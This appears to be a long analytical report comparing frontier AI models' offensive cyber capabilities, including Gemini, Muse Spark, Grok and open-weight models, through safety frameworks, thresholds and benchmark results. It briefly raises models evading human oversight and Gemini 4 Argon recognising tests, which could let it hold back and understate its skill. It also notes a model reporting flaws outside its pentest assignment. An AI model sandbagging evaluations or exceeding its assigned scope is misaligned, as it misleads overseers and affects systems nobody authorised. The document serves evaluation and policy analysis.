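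Google used to test for a second cyber level. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists tests for a "Cyber Autonomy Level 1" alongside the uplift level and says Google's model reached neither. Version 3.1 has only the uplift level. Google therefore has no separate level for a model that can attack on its own, an ability central to OpenAI's Critical level. Such a model would still count under the uplift level if it made severe harm more likely.

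Google sets an alert threshold below the CCL, meant to warn it before a model reaches the CCL between two full assessments. When a model crosses the threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of added safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when an old test has become too easy, but it also lets Google change the conditions under which it is warned about its own models.

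A model that reaches the CCL itself faces stricter requirements. Before releasing it outside the company, Google must have safeguards and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve the release. These conditions don't apply to use within Google, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

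Google also recommends security for models at the CCL that is meant to stop theft by insiders and well-resourced groups, but not by states. Google accepts that state attackers might want such a model, but argues that defenders could adapt with automated tools after a theft, so stronger protection is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This argument is weakest for zero-days, which a thief could exploit before anyone had a patch.

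Under another provision, Google may weigh the risk of a release partly by whether a rival's public model has the same skills and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less danger. The same Gemini model could therefore need strong safeguards at one time and lighter ones a year later.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability than the CCLs. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade human oversight. Cyber has no TCL, so a model that helped criminals with many minor attacks might cross no formal cyber level except the alert threshold, although Google's general safety policies would still apply to it.

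### How Google tested Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the company turns test results into a judgement. Google's staff began by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and worms. For each attack, they asked one or two experts what the attackers had spent on each of seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final objective. They also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

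If phase *i* costs *c*ᵢ and AI takes over a share *a*ᵢ of it, the cost of the attack falls from Σ *c*ᵢ to

Σ *c*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ),

leaving aside the price of running the model. Suppose that writing the exploit makes up 20% of the cost of an attack. A model that fully automates it makes the attack a fifth cheaper. Another model, which can't write exploits at all but takes over a quarter of the remaining work, has the same effect. Google's approach therefore gives less weight to exploit development than most of the debate about Mythos does.

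The tests cover four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Google and an outside firm developed 50 CTF challenges for these skills, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Each one tests a single difficult step, such as developing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google expected this set to become too easy for models, so the same firm helped it build 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. In these, a model may have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, map what lies behind it, and then exploit a second flaw.

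Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set and none of the 13 in the new one. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved none. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had before it, but had not reached the CCL.

The score of 11 is generous because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 53% chance of passing a challenge. The result is good evidence that the model can sometimes perform hard steps, but not that it can do so reliably. The model also found an unintended shortcut on two challenges. Google's experts reviewed those runs, decided that it could probably have solved both challenges in the intended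 way, and counted them as solved.

Improved tools may account for part of the progress. Gemini 3 Pro was given a higher step limit, a web search tool and a tool for reading long files. It did not get more attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 per challenge. Google acknowledged that the changed setup rules out a strict comparison, but said it cared more about measuring the newest model accurately.

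Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on the new challenges is more informative. If Google allowed 75 attempts on these too, the model would probably have solved at least once any challenge that it could solve in more than about 4% of runs. However, Google called the result preliminary and reported only whether the model completed the whole attack, so a model that failed at the last step would score the same as one that failed at the first. The result shows that Gemini 3 Pro could not complete a realistic attack, but no other developer has published results on these challenges, so it is unknown whether another company's model could have done so in November 2025.

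Google also had outside specialists, whom it did not name, test a similar, slightly earlier version. They found it faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but weaker on hard ones.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, says in its entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Google found the model more capable in cyber than its predecessor, and that it had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

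Google then released no new Pro model for months. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists four cards dated between May and September for smaller, faster models (Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash). In late July, the only full safety report on Google DeepMind's safety page was still the one for Gemini 3 Pro. So when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, Google's strongest public model was one that Google had placed below its own critical level two months earlier.

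Google also has a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The index, whose newest entry dates from 5 November, lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash but no separate one for the cyber version. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, ran a penetration test in which the models had to probe live web systems without seeing the source code. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon did better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the targets, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they could be exploited. This result doesn't compare either model with a competitor's.

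Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected defenders in what it calls the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that members of the programme, like Google's own teams, get a version without cyber guardrails, Google's word for safeguards. This is unusual. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue customers, by contrast, get a version of GPT-6 Astra that still refuses some work. Paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were due to get Argon next, with safeguards. Google said that monitors follow the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

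Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has chapters on the model's cyber skill, tests by outsiders and resistance to jailbreaks. Its main finding, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that the model is a significant step up from earlier Gemini models and that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL).

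This wording is vaguer than Google's earlier findings. The Gemini 3 Pro report set out a designation for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". A model that may be *approaching* a threshold might still be some way below it, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether Google thinks Argon is probably below the threshold or has no firm view. Google did add safeguards in response to the change in capability, so the practical effect may be much the same.

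| Model | Date of card or report | Google's finding on cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the CCL |

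The blogger welcomed the Argon report's length, 217 pages, but couldn't work out what many of its scores meant. He also accused Google of choosing between two older models so that Argon won every comparison, though his clearest example concerned flattery of users, not cyber. More important for capability tests, he observed that Argon recognises much more often than earlier models that it is being tested. A model that notices a test could hold back, and its scores would then understate its skill. Google had looked for cases of Gemini 3 Pro holding back and found none. For Argon, the blogger sees evidence both for and against it.

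Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability that exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether a patch existed, so outsiders can't check how hard the flaw was to find. It is also unclear whether the earlier models had the same tools and budget. Argon is cheap enough for long searches. Its introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens is a quarter of what Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, and the planned increase would raise it to half.

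### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google's models found real vulnerabilities well before they could solve the company's hard test challenges. They found them through Big Sleep, a system that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day researchers. Big Sleep gives a Gemini model a tool for browsing a program's code, an isolated environment for running Python scripts, and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step. The model reads the code and guesses where it might fail, then writes an input meant to trigger the failure and runs the program on it. A crash confirms that something is wrong, and the model uses the result of each run to revise its guess.

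In November 2024, the team announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and programs. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. The team had narrowed the search by showing the model recent changes to the code and asking it to look for similar problems nearby. By August 2025, Google had announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source programs such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which process video and images. Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw itself, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them out.

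CodeMender, which Google introduced in October 2025, repairs security flaws in software. A Gemini model proposes a change to the code, and conventional tools test it. Some analyse the code without running it, while others run the program on random inputs or compare its behaviour before and after the change. A second AI agent criticises the patch, and the first revises it. People review the result before it goes to a project's maintainers. In its first six months, the system contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest with 4.5 million lines of code.

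These achievements owe more to the system as a whole than to the model. The SQLite discovery is the clearest example. It came from the Gemini models of 2024, and a slightly later model, the experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved none of the hard challenges in Google's own tests. Big Sleep's designers made up for the model's weakness by choosing a promising place to look, supplying good tools and discarding guesses that led to no crash, which wasted only computing time.

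The number of vulnerabilities Big Sleep has found is weak evidence of how well Gemini would perform with a rival's tools, or how well a rival's model would perform inside Big Sleep. Google now claims that Argon can find, confirm and patch critical flaws by itself, work that Google had divided between the two systems. If that is true, more of the capability now comes from the model itself.

### Weaker at attack, or less tested?

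Google's record could mean that Gemini models are worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's at attacking systems, or that they are about as good but have faced fewer public tests.

Some independent tests did include a Gemini model. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ranked Argon third in its *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs. Argon's score on 5 November was 77.86%, practically the same as the 77.98% of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but Argon used more than twice as many tokens and cost almost four times as much per task. A Gemini model also has a score on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer attacks. Outside specialists tested Gemini 3 Pro and Argon too, though Google chose and commissioned them.

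The gaps are in the tests that come closest to a real attack, such as Zero Energy and FrontierCyber. Even the Frontier Model Forum, Google's own trade body, tends to cite other companies' models. Its *The AI Security Landscape* gives Mythos and GPT-5.5 as the examples of extraordinary cyber performance.

The evidence suggests that Google's models trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. Google's best public model at the time was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessor had failed every complete attack in Google's own tests only months earlier. Part of the gap was due to timing, because Google did not release a larger model until the autumn.

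Argon's offensive skill is harder to judge. Google reports that it scored a record 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and hacking skill has tended to rise with coding skill. Argon also ties with GPT-6 Astra at 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing vulnerabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. These results make it unlikely that Argon is far behind at understanding flaws, but they don't measure exploit development or movement through a network, the skills Mythos and Astra are best known for.

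The order in which the companies announced their thresholds isn't much help in comparing the models either. OpenAI declared Critical for Astra based on what the model could do, while Google was estimating how much harm Argon might add. Both companies could be right even if Astra fell short of Google's CCL or Argon met part of OpenAI's definition of Critical.

Testing Argon on Zero Energy without its cyber guardrails would provide much better evidence. Both Astra models solved that range and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the result would at least show whether Argon performs more like the Astra models or GPT-5.6 Sol on it.

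## How do Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers compare?

Meta's own results put its Muse Spark models well behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at writing exploits and carrying out long attacks. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, and a test reported in November found a smaller gap. xAI's Grok models are missing from most of these comparisons.

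### Meta's cyber thresholds

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, sorts models into three levels of risk. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta describes. It is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release would make such a scenario possible in a way nothing else does and Meta can't reduce the risk. Everything else is "moderate or lower". Meta has three scenarios for cyber:

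- An attacker breaks into an organisation with security typical of its kind, at much less cost or in much less time than before, and causes mass casualties or heavy financial loss.
- A model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find.
- Criminals run fraud, extortion or scams on a much larger scale by automating work such as choosing victims, writing to them and moving the money.

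These definitions fall between OpenAI's, which describe skills, and Google's, which describes harm. The month of expert work in the second scenario is a fairly concrete measure, but Meta doesn't define "substantially". The first scenario requires only typical security, yet one of the skills Meta lists for it is breaking into hardened company networks without setting off detection. It is therefore unclear whether a model that could break into many ordinary companies but not a hardened one would count.

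Meta compares the cost of an attack with its cost in a world without frontier AI. It therefore can't rate a model below High just because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Google, by contrast, may consider rivals' public models when deciding whether to release its own.

Meta assigns a model's risk level before it adds safeguards. It may still release a model rated High if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", so the level mostly determines how much protection a model needs.

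### Why Muse Spark's knowledge didn't make it a good attacker

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the first of the new models, which runs the Meta AI assistant. The report includes results from WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test on types of vulnerability and methods of attack; Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks; and CyberGym.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
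|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (knowledge) | 89.8% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Cybench (CTF tasks) | 65.4% | – | 93.0% | – |
| CyberGym (causing a crash) | 43.5% | – | 66.6% | – |

All four models score within 1.2 percentage points of each other on WMDP-Cyber, the knowledge test. Meta gives GPT-5.4's score as 90.1% elsewhere in the same report, which would narrow the range further. But Opus 4.6 beat Muse Spark by 28 points on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym, so a high WMDP-Cyber score is nearly useless for telling which model is the better attacker.

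Meta's study of how the two models worked on CyberGym helps explain why. Muse Spark could usually find the faulty function. It then wrote an input meant to crash the program and, if that failed, guessed another. Opus 4.6 rebuilt the program with a tool that reports memory errors, added tracing to see why its input hadn't reached the flaw, and ran the project's own software for generating test inputs. Muse Spark had the same kinds of tools but mostly didn't use them. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model recognises a buffer overflow, but not whether it investigates why its first attack failed.

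The harness doesn't explain the gap. When Meta ran Opus 4.6 in the simple harness it used for Muse Spark, Opus scored 72.2% on CyberGym, more than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic left out three of the 40 Cybench tasks, but Opus would still have scored 86% if it had failed all three. Meta's rules helped Muse Spark a little by letting it submit up to 100 answers per Cybench task. Its score fell by 5.6 points when Meta allowed only one.

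*Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, the firm that later tested GPT-6 Astra, reports that Muse Spark solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges, each testing a single skill. Irregular ran each challenge 20 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once, so these results don't show that Muse Spark could do such work reliably. The model completed none of Irregular's full attack scenarios. It could scout a network and sometimes get into the first machine, but it failed to move from there to others.

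Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as "moderate or lower", and Irregular agreed that the model did not materially change the threat from cyberattacks. Irregular thought it might help a skilled attacker with narrow tasks, such as identifying a known type of flaw.

For the scam scenario, Meta used a test by the firm Charlemagne Labs in which a model tries to persuade a sceptical simulated victim to do something such as click a link. Muse Spark scored 57 out of 100, slightly above the best of four open-weight models. Its successor scored 5 in July. Such a large drop is unlikely to reflect a loss of skill. The scoring or the setup probably changed, so the two figures don't show a trend. Meta also doubts that conversation is the main thing that limits scammers.

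### Muse Spark 1.1 and the High level

Ten weeks after the first report came Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July. The new model was much better at almost everything Meta tested. All figures in this table are for single attempts:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Best rival result Meta cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta's own selection of 198 CTF tasks | 72.0% | 89.9% | – |
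| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) |
| Irregular's single-skill challenges | 48.1% | 67.0% | – |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | – | 5 of 869 tasks | 216 of 869 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, had reached the High level for cyber, so it "conservatively" adopted that level. The report's opening summary makes a stronger claim, that the model had demonstrated capabilities that could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. The section with the test results supports only the weaker claim.

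Meta uses CTF tasks as a first filter, and models that do well on them move on to harder tests. Muse Spark 1.1 passed the filter easily but did less well on the harder tests. Meta calls its CyberGym result mid-field. The model failed more than 99% of the tasks in ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit for a known flaw. Doubling the time limit to four hours raised the number it solved from five to seven. It completed one of Irregular's ten full attack scenarios, once in 20 attempts.

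These results suggest that the High rating was a precaution. Meta also had another reason to be cautious, because outside developers could now build on the model through an API, which lets them give it standing instructions and connect it to hacking tools. The first Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same label, High, although Sol solved 43 times as many ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's tests used a different harness, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the harness probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The two companies therefore use High for very different levels of skill, and a reader who compared only the labels would think the models equally dangerous.

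Short challenges can mislead in much the same way. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 73% on Irregular's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% in that category when Irregular tested it for OpenAI. If the challenges were similar, the two models look fairly close, yet one can write exploits for real programs and the other almost never can. In evasion, Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 48%, no better than its predecessor and only a little below GPT-6 Astra's 52%. Avoiding detection seems to be the one skill that has hardly improved in newer models from any developer.

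Customers get a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that refuses most harmful requests. On 80 prompts asking for help with offensive cyber work, often presented as a security engineer's ordinary tasks, it gave a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta wrote these prompts itself, but its model also did best on Poly-Guard, another misuse test in the report. However, it also refused 5.7% of harmless cyber requests, compared with between 0.1% and 2.2% for the other three models.

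Meta may not publish results this detailed for later versions of Muse Spark. Its framework calls for a new report when Meta trains a model from scratch or uses substantially more computing power, or when a model crosses a risk threshold or its dangerous skills materially increase. Smaller updates keep the rating of the model they build on. Meta therefore decides whether a new version has changed enough to need its own cyber tests.

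### Grok in an outside test

There is much less evidence on xAI's Grok models. Meta lists xAI among the companies that run Cybench before releasing a model, but that test can no longer distinguish the models most capable of attacks from the rest. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 93% on it and could write almost no exploits, so a similar score for a Grok model would not show that its abilities are close to Mythos's. Meta left Grok out of its own comparisons.

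One test that did include xAI was run by A Security, an Israeli firm that sells an automated hacking system made up of four AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the firm ran this system with seven models. Five were closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and two were the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The targets were web applications built for the test, each with 14 planted flaws and defences such as firewalls and limits on the number of requests.

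DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%, so Grok can't have done better than that. Each application had 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12, a difference of one flaw. Because the models also received 100 leads to follow up, the test measured how well they confirm and exploit suspected flaws in small web applications much more than how well they find flaws on their own.

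A Security tested no Anthropic model, so its results don't show how Grok compares with Claude. The test used planted flaws, so it also can't show whether Grok could find a zero-day in a browser or take over a network. The results are more useful for comparing costs. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, which is also open-weight, cost $10.49, so open-weight models aren't always cheap. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan, including the search for leads.

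DeepSeek reported flaws outside its assignment on at least 4.5% of its leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. This fault matters more to defenders than to criminals, because a penetration tester who strays outside the assignment may attack a system that the client never agreed to include.

### How far open-weight models lag

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how their models are used, block requests and ban users. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control the copies people run privately, and users can often undo the refusal training with little effort. Defenders therefore need to know how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, because that is roughly how long they have to prepare.

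*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives UK AISI's first public estimate of this gap. The institute tests an open-weight model, finds closed models that scored about the same, and counts the months between their release dates.

It applied this to two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that take an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

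The second was UK AISI's cyber ranges, including the 32-step network The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. The four-to-seven-month figure comes from these two GLM-5.2 results. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even at release. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the headline figure describes only the best open-weight model of the time.

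UK AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few. It is also hard to tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of its plan. The estimate may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because UK AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a longer lag of six to ten months.

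If closed models start improving faster, an open-weight model can be fewer months behind them and still further below them in skill. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only earlier models. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on this range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

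For the same reason, UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump. Past models may have caught up quickly because the skills they needed were easier to copy. The estimate measures how long open-weight models took to reach the level of February 2026, and using it to predict when an open-weight Mythos will arrive assumes that the next step will take no longer.

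Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps most where failed attempts go unnoticed.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, provided the first evidence on whether open-weight models could repeat the April jump. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US counterpart of UK AISI.

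Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days earlier, completed it in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. By this measure, an open-weight model took just over three months to do what had made Mythos stand out in April. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, and by then the best closed models completed the range in six or seven of ten attempts.

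Kimi K3 was further behind at exploit development. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for early steps, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41. How far open-weight models lag therefore depends a great deal on the skill. They caught up first at taking over weakly defended networks, which requires few new exploits.

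The two institutes also place models on a common scale of cyber skill, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For a gap of *d* points:

odds of the stronger model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(*d*/400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. Kimi K3's rating is less certain than those of other models because the institutes based it on ExploitBench alone, while the other ratings draw on a wider range of tasks.

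The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards. Ordinary criminals can't get those versions, so for them the practical gap is smaller than the one in the tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. An attacker might well get further with Kimi K3 than with a stronger closed model that refuses most offensive work.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview. But Z.ai could not adjust the safeguards in downloaded copies after those two weeks, whereas Anthropic can keep adjusting its own after a release.

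### The Vals test

Vals AI, the company behind the CyberBench ranking, tested how well models break into simulated company networks. WIRED reported the results in November 2026, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarised the story. In the first of two scenarios, the models had to get into a corporate network through its public website. The Last Ones range doesn't test this stage of an attack, because models start inside the network. The second scenario was harder because the models had to compromise one company to reach another's network.

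The restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for Daybreak customers did best, achieving about 81% of the objectives. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder scenario, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21.

The overall percentages are averages across the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on the same test. If both scenarios count equally, DeepSeek must have scored slightly higher in the easier one, with about 78% to GPT-6 Sol's 75%. All of OpenAI's lead would then come from the harder scenario, where GPT-6 Sol scored 87% and DeepSeek 68%. Kimi K3's results were similar, with the open-weight model doing better on the easier parts of an attack and falling behind as the attack became longer or more technical.

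An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, pointed out that low prices also help companies test their own systems.

The result doesn't show that open-weight models had caught up with the frontier. Vals used only two simulated networks and scored models by the objectives they completed, so a model could score 73% without reaching the final target. The closed model it tested was also not OpenAI's most capable at cyberattacks. Mediafax gives no figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as Critical, or for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, thinks open-weight models can already contribute to advanced attacks, but warns that American companies may have stronger unreleased systems.

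Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardened range, would be a much stricter test, but the institute has published no result there for an open-weight model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time, and Sol was far better than Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, so Kimi K3 would very probably fail too. An attempt would cost little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, as Help Net Security reports, and at the price UK AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4-Pro, those tokens would cost less than a dollar. If an open-weight model trailed GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, it could solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027, but the lag behind the Astra models may be longer.

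## What do tests that compare the developers show?

A developer's tests of its own model may show progress, but they seldom show who is ahead, because that requires rival models to attempt the same tasks. On shared tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about level in April 2026. In May, results for a newer version of Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a clear lead in writing exploits for well-defended software. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher on complete attacks than Anthropic's June model. A ranking by the US defence contractor Booz Allen put Claude models first in early September and again in late October, but its first edition did not include Astra.

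### UK AISI tests both models

In April, the AI Security Institute published its first results for Mythos Preview, which compared it only with older models. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

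On 30 April the institute added GPT-5.5, which solved 71.4% (±8.0 points) of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% (±8.7 points) for Mythos Preview. If the two margins of error are independent, the margin on the difference is √(8.0² + 8.7²), or about 11.8 points, so the 2.8-point lead doesn't show which model was better, though The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had edged ahead. The institute's two figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by 4.4 points, which is more than GPT-5.5's lead.

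GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also performed similarly on The Last Ones, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected, which was a fair reading of the results at the time.

The results changed within weeks because Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The new checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No other model had finished that range. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so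 its failure didn't show whether it could handle industrial equipment.

Six against three looks like a large lead, but ten runs per model are too few to establish one. Suppose the two models were equally good. Together they had nine successes in 20 runs, and the probability that *k* of the nine fall to Mythos Preview is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Adding up all the splits at least as uneven as six to three gives 0.37. This is Fisher's exact test, and it means that equally good models would produce a gap this wide more than a third of the time. For Cooling Tower, with three successes against none, the figure is 0.21. The two ranges point the same way, which helps a little, but a one-sided test that combines them still gives about 0.10. If the true success rates on The Last Ones were 60% and 30%, the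 institute would need more than 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

UK AISI had plenty of short tasks, but the models hardly failed any. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once the institute lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

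UK AISI had kept the limit on computing low on purpose, so that it could compare new models with old ones and still see some failures. In a later post, it reported that raising the limit changes a model's measured skill and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving.

### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

Two harder tests came out in May and separated the models much better. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine, with the usual defences on. The model receives the patch that fixed each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, only to exploit it. It has 300 turns to build an exploit, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The test limits turns rather than time or money so that slow or expensive models don't look less skilled than they are.

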